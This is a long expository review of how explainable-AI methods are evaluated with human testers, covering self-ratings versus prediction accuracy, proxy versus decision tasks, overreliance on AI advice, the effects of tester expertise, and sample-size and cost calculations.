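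These results are consistent with the Ms. Pacman experiment if ratings mostly reflect how easy an explanation is to take in. The drawings of the coffee world and the sentences about danger were both easy to take in and informative. The sentence about Ms. Pacman's next move was easy too, but gave little information about her goal. The reward forecast contained a useful clue, but Towers and colleagues note that it was the most technical of the four explanations. This is a conjecture, because no study here varied ease and information separately.

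### How well people judge their own understanding

The confidence ratings in the Ms. Pacman experiment are more informative than the overall ratings because each one applies to a single answer. Participants marked 859 of the 1,600 answers as confident or very confident. Of these, 38% were right, compared with 33% of the neutral answers and 29% of the unconfident ones. Confident answers were therefore slightly more likely to be right, but most of them were still wrong.

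| Explanation | Unconfident or very unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video | 38% | 48.9% | 55.9% | 60.3% |
| Reward forecast | 35% | 32.6% | 36.9% | 35.5% |
| Next action | 33% | 28.7% | 29.7% | 20.8% |
| Saliency map | 18% | 25.2% | 23.8% | 24.4% |

People were right more often when they felt surer with the video, but with the next-action sentence, only 20.8% of their very confident answers were correct. Towers and colleagues say that accuracy fell as confidence rose for this method, but the 20.8% is ten correct answers out of 48, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 34%. Very confident people may have been no less accurate than the others, though they were probably not much better than chance.

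Towers and colleagues also found no correlation between people's overall ratings of a method and their accuracy with it. This is weak evidence because each person answered only four questions per method. Someone who would get half of such questions right in the long run has about a 31% chance of getting none or one right out of four, and the same chance of getting three or four right. This much luck would weaken the correlation even if people knew exactly how good they were with each method. Towers and colleagues would ask more questions per method if they ran the survey again.

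In a 20-question test, Baer and colleagues asked 200 participants to predict whether a simulated AI would put a curve in class A or class B. Participants saw a heat map that was supposed to highlight the part of the curve that mattered, but for some groups the researchers shifted the highlighting so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right part. Participants had 20 practice trials with feedback before the test, and afterwards rated the explanations on five items adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale.

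When the heat maps were fully correct, ratings had a weak to moderate correlation with hit rates, between 0.28 and 0.43 depending on the item. In the other groups, most of the correlations were close to zero. The two worst groups could hardly have shown a stronger correlation, because they averaged 54% and 53% where chance was 50%, and most of the differences between their members were luck. The 85% group is better evidence because it still included people who predicted well, yet ratings did not distinguish them from the rest.

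The averages show a mismatch between ratings and understanding even without calculating a correlation. In the groups with 70% and 55% correct heat maps, nobody correctly predicted more than three-quarters of the AI's answers, yet 40% and 37% respectively agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct heat maps, 59% agreed.

Psychologists call a similar overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People believe they understand how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people using a system that estimates the risk that a borrower will default. A table of loan requests showed how much each detail had raised or lowered the estimate. A researcher supervised 40 participants by video call, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. All of them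 rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages.

| After participants had | Supervised | Alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| seen the estimates without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| written down how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| predicted its output in eight cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seen their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised group got 2.85 of the eight predictions right on average and the other group got 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Making the predictions did not lower either group's average rating, but seeing the results did, so people evidently could not tell while answering that most of their predictions were wrong. The crowd workers' ratings ended up lower than they had been before any explanation was shown. Writing down an explanation lowered ratings significantly only in the supervised group, which spent 11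 minutes on it, compared with seven in the other group.

The early ratings may still have been accurate. Chromik and colleagues told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the details. A person can know that credit history matters more than education and still be unable to place a borrower's risk within a 20-point band, as most of the test required.

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, a preliminary study from 2021, also tested explanations from the SHAP family. It found that people wrongly felt these explanations showed them how to change an outcome. For example, a loan applicant who reads that her income counted against her may feel she knows what to do, but she has not learned how much more income she would need.

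People can also fail to notice that they have learned something. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites one in which showing people a system's inner workings improved their measured understanding but did not significantly change how well they felt they understood it. In the StarCraft II experiment by Madumal and colleagues, the people who predicted best did not rate their understanding significantly higher either. A researcher therefore cannot correct ratings by subtracting a fixed amount for overconfidence.

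### What ratings can add

In Baer and colleagues' study, the five rating items correlated strongly with one another, at 0.65 to 0.83, but their average correlations with hit rates across the groups never exceeded 0.24. Like the satisfaction ratings described earlier, they seem to reflect one general impression, so a rise in them is a real effect on that impression. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, reports that explanations written by a language model raised 128 participants' perceived understanding by 0.35 and perceived trust by 0.26.

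Some impressions matter in themselves, and hit rates don't measure them. In the coffee experiment, people with and without the drawings took about the same time over each scenario (3.6 and 3.7 minutes), but those with the drawings reported less mental effort. That difference would matter to someone who has to supervise an agent all day.

Ratings also help a developer decide what to fix. Testers gave the reward forecast low ratings, but some managed to use a clue in it, so a clearer chart might be worth trying. They rated the next-action sentence higher, but their hit rate with it was close to chance, so rewriting it would probably achieve little unless the new version also gave people more information about the goal.

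The Ms. Pacman results also support Gyevnar and Towers' advice to compare confidence with accuracy. People who watched the video could rely on it more when they felt sure and look for other evidence when they did not. With the saliency map, even people who felt very confident were no more likely to be right than if they had guessed.

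## Does predicting a system show useful understanding of it?

Some researchers who distrust ratings also distrust prediction scores. Outside an experiment, people rarely need to guess a system's output, because they can just run the system. A doctor needs to decide whether to accept a diagnosis, and a developer needs to find out what is wrong with a program. Predicting the output is only a proxy for these tasks, so an explanation that improves people's predictions may not help the doctor or the developer.

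### The same explanations in two tasks

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested nearly identical explanations in both kinds of task. They used 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI judged 18 plates correctly and six incorrectly.

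The study compared two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of plates the AI considered similar, so people had to work out what the plates had in common. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, sometimes wrongly. In one case it had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon. Each participant saw photographs for 12 plates and ingredient lists for the other 12.

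Buçinca and colleagues recruited 200 crowd workers for the proxy task and kept 183. These participants saw a plate of food, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, participants judged the fat content themselves. Of the 102 people kept for this task, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone, and 18 had no help from the AI.

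| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Predicted the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Same, when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

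People trusted and preferred the examples in the proxy task but the ingredient lists in the decision task. However, they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes in the decision task with the ingredient lists than with the examples (p = .01). Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

This is good evidence against using preferences from one task to choose an explanation for another. It is weaker evidence against hit rates, which were equal and so did not favour the wrong explanation. However, a researcher who relied on hit rates would have missed the advantage of the examples.

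The prediction test was also poor. Participants knew the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would be right. The average was 64%, which suggests that many people were confused about the task or about how to use the explanations. A better prediction test might have detected the difference.

Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the reversal. People doing the proxy task had to study the explanations, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding. People making decisions could skip that work and accept the recommendation. When 11 people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the examples, as people doing the proxy task had. Talking may have made them study the explanations, but the difference in participants could also explain the result.

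### Better predictions and worse corrections

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides stronger evidence for the objection, from four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predicted price. Every version gave the same rounded price for each apartment, so only the presentation differed.

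Participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they did not follow it significantly more closely than other participants did, even though people were generally less accurate than the model and following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

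The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were far too high. People who could see the model's weights were less likely to correct these prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information had distracted them from the odd layouts. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the difference. Seeing how a simple model worked had therefore helped people predict it but, without such a note, made them worse at noticing its mistakes.

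### Describing an agent and predicting it

An explanation can also improve people's general understanding without improving their predictions. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues measured both in 124 students who had not studied computer science or taken an AI course (*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 2019), and published a fuller analysis in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

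The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each of 14 decision points, it had to attack an object in one of the quadrants. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its friends suffered damage. After destroying something, it moved to a new map with its remaining health.

One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. The bars were possible because the agent estimated six kinds of reward separately and added them up:

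Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the future points it will earn if it takes action a in situation s, and Q_c(s, a) is the part that comes from reward type c. Suppose the agent estimates that it will gain 120 points for destroying one fort but lose 30 for damage to friends, a total of 90. For another fort, it estimates a gain of 100 and a loss of 40, a total of 60. The first total is higher, so it attacks the first fort, and the bars show the gain and loss that make up each total.

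Participants predicted each attack before they saw it, and then saw the explanation for it. An explanation could therefore help only with later decisions. At the end, participants described in writing how the agent worked, and the researchers marked the descriptions out of 100:

- 25 points for saying that the agent acts consistently
- 25 for saying that it tries to maximise its score
- 25 for saying that it attacks enemies rather than friends
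- 12.5 for saying that it prefers large targets, and 12.5 for healthy ones.

The descriptions gained a few extra points for finer observations and lost a few for misconceptions. Two researchers independently marked a fifth of the descriptions and agreed about 90% of the time. One of them marked the rest.

Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = .005). The published analysis implies a difference of about 23 points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 38. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than those who did not (p = .012). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = .086). Each explanation probably helped a little on its own, but with about 30 people per group, only the combined gain was large enough to detect.

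Participants also learned different things from the two explanations. Of the 46 who wrote that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen reward bars, and of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen saliency maps. The combined group saw four rows of saliency maps instead of one, and the extra maps may account for some of its advantage.

The predictions showed no such advantage. Each of the four groups, including the control group, was the most accurate at several decisions. At three decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the control group the most accurate. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. Scoring the predictions with Koujalgi and colleagues' partial credit did not reveal an advantage either.

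One control participant correctly predicted an attack, reasoning that the target had "the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". But according to the marking scheme, the agent generally prefers healthy targets, so the same reasoning would have earned no credit in a written description.

The description score has problems too. Its four main ideas describe what the designers wanted the agent to do, which may differ from what the agent learned. Reward bars also show points, so people who saw them could easily write that the agent wanted points.

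### One action and two aims

The soldier could be a guard, which attacks the skeleton nearest the villager, or a hunter, which attacks the skeleton nearest itself. In 17 of 20 test situations, these are the same skeleton, so both make the same move.

Suppose a player watches the hunter but believes it is a guard. She predicts 17 of its 20 moves correctly, or 85%. A second player knows it is a hunter but misjudges its route a quarter of the time, so she predicts 15 correctly, or 75%. The first player scores higher, but her mistake may lead her to farm beside the villager after the hunter has left.

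If the two versions made different moves in ten of the 20 situations, the first player's hit rate would fall to 50%, and the second player's would probably stay near 75%. But the researcher can choose such situations only by anticipating the mistaken belief. Asking testers to name the goal is more direct. In the Ms. Pacman experiment, people who read what the agent would do next were barely better than chance at naming its goal.

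### Testing the person and the AI together

An alternative to prediction tests is to have people make the real decision with the AI's help and count how often they are right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) sets a demanding standard called complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. In the earlier studies it reviews, people working with the AI always did worse than the AI alone.

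The largest review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combines 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

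Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and others that used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy on several tasks. People were 55% accurate alone at spotting fake hotel reviews and 69% with the AI. At identifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. A researcher who tested one explanation on hotel reviews and another on birds could easily mistake the difference between the tasks for an effect of the explanations.

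She also needs a group that sees recommendations without explanations. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) makes this point after finding that an AI's predictions improved people's decisions but that adding explanations did not significantly improve them further. In the food experiment, people were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with both recommendations and explanations. Without the recommendations-only group, the explanations would have seemed to add 28 percentage points instead of six.

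Even the six points may not reflect better understanding. The AI was right about 75% of the plates, so people would have scored 75% if a meaningless sentence had persuaded them to accept every recommendation. That is slightly better than they did with the real explanations. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises the same doubt about studies in which explanations improved joint performance but people still did no better than the AI alone.

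Following a system when it is wrong is called overreliance. The food question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. When the AI was wrong, people agreed with it 52% of the time with ingredient lists and 37% of the time with examples. The AI was usually right, so this difference barely shows in the overall scores, which work out at about 73% with ingredient lists and 74% with examples.

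A more accurate AI could reverse the ranking even if the explanations stayed the same. If people kept following right and wrong recommendations at the same rates, they would score higher overall with ingredient lists than with examples once the AI was right more than five times in six. If it was right 95% of the time, they would score about 79% with ingredient lists and 77% with examples. This is only an illustration, because the three-point difference between the explanations when the AI was right was not statistically significant, and people might treat a more accurate AI differently.

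Averages can also hide individuals who use the AI well. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis in which 24 of 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also saw neutral explanations.

### How much an explanation could add

A joint test may also leave an explanation little room to help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, suggest calculating the possible gain before recruiting anyone:

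Δ = R_X − R_∅

R_X is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who knows the details of each case, R_∅ is the best average score without those details, and Δ is the difference between them. In a medical example, a doctor scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy and 0.5 for doing no biopsy. Δ is about 0.12, estimated from hospital records and chest X-rays. If doctors already score 0.10 above R_∅, an explanation can add at most 0.02, so a trial that finds no improvement is weak evidence against the explanation.

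Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed only from the case details and the AI's prediction can't help an ideal decision-maker, who already has both. It can help only people who don't make full use of what they see. Its value to them is the difference between their average scores with and without it, which only an experiment can measure.

Participants may also need time to learn when the AI is reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' review. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people working with the AI performed 0.31 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.48) worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. With both explanations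 and feedback, they performed 0.30 better, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

Only 24 of the 370 comparisons included both, and no study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so Berger and colleagues can't show that feedback caused the difference. Still, a joint test without feedback may underestimate how much an explanation helps people who would normally find out whether the AI was right. It is a fairer test for decisions whose outcomes people learn late or never.

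### Choosing a test for the job

To test whether an explanation helps with debugging, a researcher can plant a known fault in an agent and count how many developers find it with and without the explanation. She should also count the faults they report that aren't there. Anderson and colleagues' tank agent had a real fault. It expected large penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. Only eight participants described this, and all of them had seen reward bars. Predicting the next attack would probably not have revealed the fault, since the trained agent avoided attacking friends whenever it could. When planting a fault is impractical, questions about the agent's goal or about altered situations are a better substitute than asking people to predict its next action.

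If people have to decide when to rely on a system, the test should have them make those decisions with both correct and incorrect recommendations. The researcher should report how often they follow each kind. In the food experiment, the gap between the two rates was 41 points with examples and 29 with ingredient lists. Which explanation is better in practice also depends on how often the system is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

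In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. A player working beside the AI soldier can't veto its moves and has to choose where to farm while it acts, so teamwork needs a different test. A researcher can randomly assign players to play whole games with the same soldier, with or without the explanation, and record how often the villager survives and how much the player harvests.

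Predicting what the soldier will do is part of the player's job, so the objection to hit rates is weaker here. The researcher can pause the game and ask players where the soldier is heading. If players with the explanation harvest more but predict no better, they may have learned only to stay close to the soldier, and they could do badly when it goes somewhere they can't follow.

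## How far results depend on the testers, and what enough testers cost

The players who farm beside the soldier are not all alike. One may have played the game for years while another is still learning the rules, and an explanation that helps one of them may do nothing for the other. Xiong and colleagues leave human testers out of their benchmark partly because they expect testers of different skill to lead researchers to different conclusions. They offer no evidence for this, and whether it is true depends on what skill changes. Skilled testers may:

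- score higher whichever explanation they see
- gain more or less from an explanation than other testers do
- do best with a different explanation.

These invented hit rates for the soldier illustrate each possibility.

| What skill changes | Testers | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score only | Novices | 40% | 55% | 50% |
| | Experts | 60% | 75% | 70% |
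| Size of the gain | Novices | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| | Experts | 60% | 65% | 62% |
| Best explanation | Novices | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| | Experts | 60% | 65% | 75% |

If skill affects scores for explanations A and B equally, then a five-point lead for A among novices will also be five points among experts. Any mix of testers will show that lead, as long as both explanations get the same mix. But if novices tested A and experts, who score 20 points higher, tested B, B would seem 15 points better.

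If testers' skill changes only the size of the gain, a study with balanced groups still identifies the better explanation, but A's lead falls from ten points with novices to three with experts, which a study of experts could easily miss. If skill changes which explanation is best, two careful studies with balanced groups can reach opposite conclusions, and a study with equal numbers of novices and experts will find no difference.

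### Evidence that skill changes the score

In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) tested the same people on familiar and unfamiliar material. They showed 96 English speakers handwritten digits that an image classifier had labelled, often wrongly. Half the digits were Arabic numerals and half were in Kannada, an Indian script. The explanation for each label was three similar images from the classifier's training data, shown beside the digit.

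Participants recognised 77% of the classifier's mistakes on the familiar numerals but only 43% on the Kannada ones. They rated the explanations of those mistakes no less helpful for Kannada, at 3.71 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.49 for the familiar numerals. Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations did not help people spot mistakes in the unfamiliar script, but their experiment can't show this because everyone saw the explanations. It does show that familiarity has a large effect on scores.

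### Do experts gain more or less?

Reviews of the literature disagree on whether explanations help experts or novices more. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that experts usually gain more. *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which explanations improved understanding particularly for people with little expertise.

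Experts and novices use explanations differently. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), non-specialists treated explanations as a source of knowledge, though mostly an insufficient one, while experts compared them with what they already knew. An explanation may therefore help only novices if it teaches the basics, or only experts if it exposes a subtle error.

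*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed chest X-rays with the help of a suggested diagnosis. On half of the X-rays, arrows also pointed to the area that supported the suggestion. After adjustment for other characteristics, radiologists had 2.2 times the other doctors' odds of a correct diagnosis (95% interval 1.4 to 3.5).

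The arrows raised the radiologists' accuracy by 3.4 percentage points (p = .120) and the other doctors' by 5.7 points (p = .042). The study provides little evidence that the two groups gained different amounts, although Gaube and colleagues emphasise that the non-specialists benefited. The gains differ by only about two points, and the 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the p-values, runs from about −5 to 9 points. Their statistical model also doesn't allow the effect of the arrows to differ between the groups.

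The radiologists also had less room to improve, since they were right 88% of the time even without arrows when they thought the advice came from a human colleague. If an explanation doubles the odds of a correct answer, a tester who was right 50% of the time rises to 67%, but one who was right 90% of the time rises only to 95%. A researcher who reports only the gains, 17 and five percentage points, could wrongly conclude that the first tester used the explanation better.

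The suggested diagnosis was also always right, so doctors were correct whenever they agreed with it. The arrows may have made them more willing to agree without helping them understand the X-ray.

### Can the ranking reverse?

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, found the clearest reversal. They used Quizbowl, a trivia game in which a question appears one word at a time and players can interrupt to answer. The early clues are difficult, so strong players answer sooner. Each player had a computer partner that suggested answers, with up to three kinds of explanation:

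- a list of its guesses, with scores
- evidence, meaning passages of text that supported its top guess
- highlighting of the words in the question that had led to the guess.

Feng and Boyd-Graber analysed 1,983 answers from 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts (the experts) and 600 from 30 crowd workers (the novices). For each question, a program chose at random which combination of explanations to show. Highlighting improved accuracy most for experts, and evidence improved it most for novices. Showing the two together gave experts an additional benefit but gave novices none.

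The experts played against one another and the novices played alone, so competition may explain part of this result. The 600 novice answers are also spread over eight combinations, about 75 for each, and Feng and Boyd-Graber report no significance test for the reversal. Their analysis adjusts for how early a player answered, although the explanations affected that timing. Highlighting helped both groups most when the measure was speed instead of accuracy. With explanations, novices answered about as early as experts but less accurately, which suggests that the novices trusted the computer too readily.

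A 2024 experiment found that preferences partly reversed between people with and without AI training. In the experiment, 96 AI students and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming watched three robots take identical actions. One robot gave reasons for its actions, one only announced them, and one displayed unlabelled numbers that estimated how good each action was.

Both groups tended to rank the robot that gave reasons highest. The students thought the robot that gave numbers was more intelligent than the one that announced its actions. The untrained group showed no clear preference between those two on intelligence, but preferred the announcements on the other four questions, including how understandable the robot was. Nobody had to predict what a robot would do, so the students may have been impressed by numbers they learned very little from.

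People with similar training can differ too. *Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of explanations for an agent that plays an enlarged form of noughts and crosses. The new version added a list of the agent's five best moves. None of the 69 participants had a background in AI, but a questionnaire divided them by problem-solving style. One group had at least three of five traits, such as avoiding risks with technology and wanting full information before acting.

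Each participant made 17 predictions, and on the last one the new version had opposite effects on the two groups. One reversal among 17 predictions could easily be luck. Hamid and colleagues also measured how wrong each prediction was, using Koujalgi and colleagues' loss in value, and found several group differences that had not shown up when counting right and wrong answers. However, they judged these differences by looking at the plots, and dividing 69 people by version and style leaves an average of about 17 people in each group.

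The effect of the list of moves also depended on what people had to predict. It helped when the game continued as before, but misled them when the latest move had changed the situation. Choosing different test questions could therefore change which explanation scored best, even with the same testers.

The best way to test Xiong and colleagues' claim would be to repeat an experiment with different kinds of testers. Few researchers repeat experiments on explanations, according to a talk summarised in the seminar report *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025). Testers' skill clearly changes scores, so comparing hit rates from different papers is unsafe. It is plausible but unproven that skill often changes which explanation works best.

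If experts really do better with highlighting and novices with evidence, any single ranking of the two kinds of explanation will be wrong for one group, even if a program calculates it without human testers.

### Predicting accuracy from testers' characteristics

Towers and colleagues asked participants in the Ms. Pacman experiment about their age, gender, education and knowledge of AI and the game. They then used a linear regression to predict each person's overall accuracy from these characteristics, which together accounted for about 22% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.221). Towers and colleagues concluded that none of the characteristics predicted performance.

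That doesn't follow, because R² describes the characteristics as a set. To judge them separately, a reader needs the estimate and margin of error for each one, and the paper gives neither. An R² of 0.221 also corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between predicted and actual accuracy, which would be a substantial link if it were real.

Some of the R² of 0.221 is probably due to chance, because adding any characteristic to a regression raises R² a little. How much depends on the number of terms, which the paper does not give. If Towers and colleagues used one term for each of the five characteristics, irrelevant characteristics would give an average R² of about 0.05 with 100 people, and 0.221 would be very unlikely (p < .001). If they split the characteristics into categories and needed 15 terms, the average would be about 0.15, and 0.221 would not be unusual (p ≈ .1).

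A much lower R² would not have shown that testers' characteristics are irrelevant either. Each person answered only 16 questions, so luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of nearly 12 percentage points. The scores ranged from 6% to 56%, no wider than luck could produce among 100 equally able people. Testers were also close to guessing with most of the explanations, so those who knew more had little opportunity to show it.

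The regression also tests only for effects on overall accuracy. Suppose people who know about AI do better than others with the reward forecast and worse with the video. The two effects could cancel out, and the regression would show no effect even though the best explanation depended on the tester. To detect this, Towers and colleagues would have had to estimate the effect of each characteristic separately for each explanation.

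The participants were also crowd workers from North America and the UK whose first language was English. The survey was meant to simulate debugging, but they probably included few people who build agents, so it can't show how much experienced developers would differ from other participants.

### Dealing with differences between testers

The most direct remedy is to recruit the people who will use the explanation. Stumpf and colleagues give the example of a driver, who needs to know how to operate a car, and a mechanic, who needs to know how it works. A test on drivers won't show whether an explanation is good enough for mechanics. If both will use it, the researcher should recruit enough of each and report their results separately.

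Comprehension checks remove people who have not understood the task. Before showing any explanations, Towers and colleagues removed anyone who got both opening questions wrong. The timing matters because if a researcher removes people for misunderstanding an explanation, the most confusing explanation loses the most testers, and those who remain make it look better than it is.

Checks at the start don't catch people who lose interest later. In the Ms. Pacman experiment, people who spent longer on the questions were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.325. Towers and colleagues call the correlation weak, but with 100 people it is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ .001). Effort may have mattered as much as knowledge, so they would add attention checks throughout the survey if they repeated it.

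Random assignment makes groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has measured, but it works poorly with small groups. If a researcher randomly divides ten experts and ten novices into two groups of ten, one group will get at least seven of the experts about 18% of the time. If experts score 20 points higher than novices, a seven-to-three split makes two equally good explanations score eight points apart. With 100 testers, a split this uneven would almost never happen.

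The researcher can also show every explanation to every tester, as Towers and colleagues did, so that a skilled tester raises the scores of all the explanations rather than just one. But testers may use what they learned from one explanation when they see the next, or may be tired by the end. Randomising the order spreads these effects evenly across the explanations but doesn't remove them. If one explanation reveals that the soldier always chases the nearest skeleton, testers will still know this when they see the next one.

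Finally, a statistical model can estimate how much testers differ. A typical model for right and wrong answers is:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × explanation + c × skill + d × (explanation × skill) + u + v

The term u is how much better a particular tester is than others with the same skill rating, and v is how easy the question is. The coefficient c measures how much skill raises scores in general, and d shows whether skill changes the benefit of the explanation. A researcher who leaves out d assumes that the explanation multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount.

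Gaube and colleagues included u and v but not d. In their results, differences between doctors account for about 12% of the variation not explained by the measured characteristics and the type of advice, and differences between X-rays account for 22%. Choosing representative questions may therefore matter at least as much as choosing representative testers.

### How many answers a comparison needs

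Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new explanation raises the hit rate from 25% to 35%. She uses the 5% significance level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A standard formula gives the number of answers she needs for each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.25 and p₂ is 0.35, while 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The result is about 326 answers per condition, or 652 in total. Detecting a smaller rise, from 25% to 30%, would need nearly four times as many answers.

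The formula assumes that each answer comes from a different tester. If each tester instead answers m questions, and answers from the same tester have correlation ρ, the researcher has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four answers per tester and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3, so each condition needs about 424 answers from 106 testers.

| Questions per tester | Testers per condition, correlation 0.1 | Testers per condition, correlation 0.3 |
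| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 326 (326 answers) | 326 (326 answers) |
| 4 | 106 (424 answers) | 155 (619 answers) |
| 16 | 51 (815 answers) | 112 (1,793 answers) |
| Unlimited | At least 33 | At least 98 |

Differences in testers' skill affect cost through the correlation between answers from the same tester. If the average hit rate is 30%, a correlation of 0.1 means that testers' true hit rates have a standard deviation of about 14 points, and a correlation of 0.3 means about 25 points. A mixed pool of novices and experts therefore needs more testers than a uniform one. Asking each tester more questions helps only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.3, each condition needs at least 98 testers, however many questions they answer.

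If every tester sees both explanations, differences in general ability cancel out, so a higher correlation between a tester's answers reduces the number of testers needed. With four questions on each explanation, the researcher needs about 74 testers in total at a correlation of 0.1 and 57 at 0.3, compared with 212 and 310 if a separate group sees each explanation. These reductions depend on skill raising the scores of both explanations equally, and they shrink if some testers do better with one explanation and some with the other.

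Testing whether experts and novices gain different amounts takes many more answers, because the researcher is comparing two differences, each with its own margin of error. Detecting a ten-point difference between their gains would take about 650 independent answers in each of four groups, or 2,600 in all, four times as many as the original comparison. Half of them must come from experts. This is probably one reason the evidence on skill is so inconclusive.

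### What the answers cost

Towers and colleagues paid 100 people £5 each to answer 16 questions, a total of £500, or about 31p an answer. The median participant took 14 minutes, so the rate was about £21 an hour. At 31p an answer, a study with two conditions would cost £265 with 424 answers per condition, or £387 with 619. It would cost more if each person answered only four questions, because testers also need time to read the instructions. If the researcher still paid everyone £5, the smaller study would need 212 testers and cost £1,060, and the larger would need 310 and cost £1,550.

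Towers and colleagues suggest that a repeat of their survey show each person three explanations instead of four and ask up to 12 questions about each. At the same pace and rate of pay, 36 questions would take about 32 minutes and cost £11.25 per person.

Specialists are more expensive and harder to find. Gaube and colleagues invited staff at hospitals across the United States and Canada and offered doctors entry into a raffle. They wanted 128 radiologists and 128 other doctors but fell short in both groups. They also limited the study to eight X-rays, an estimated 10 to 15 minutes of work, because they feared a longer study would put doctors off.

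At an assumed fee of £100 an hour, those doctors would have cost about £21 each, or £4,600 for all 223. Each diagnosis would have cost about £2.60, eight times as much as an answer in the Ms. Pacman survey. The total is still affordable for many research projects, so the shortage of willing specialists may be a bigger obstacle than their fees. Experts who enjoy the task may need little payment. Feng and Boyd-Graber recruited Quizbowl enthusiasts through an online forum and offered prizes for finishing. Seven of them answered all 160 questions.

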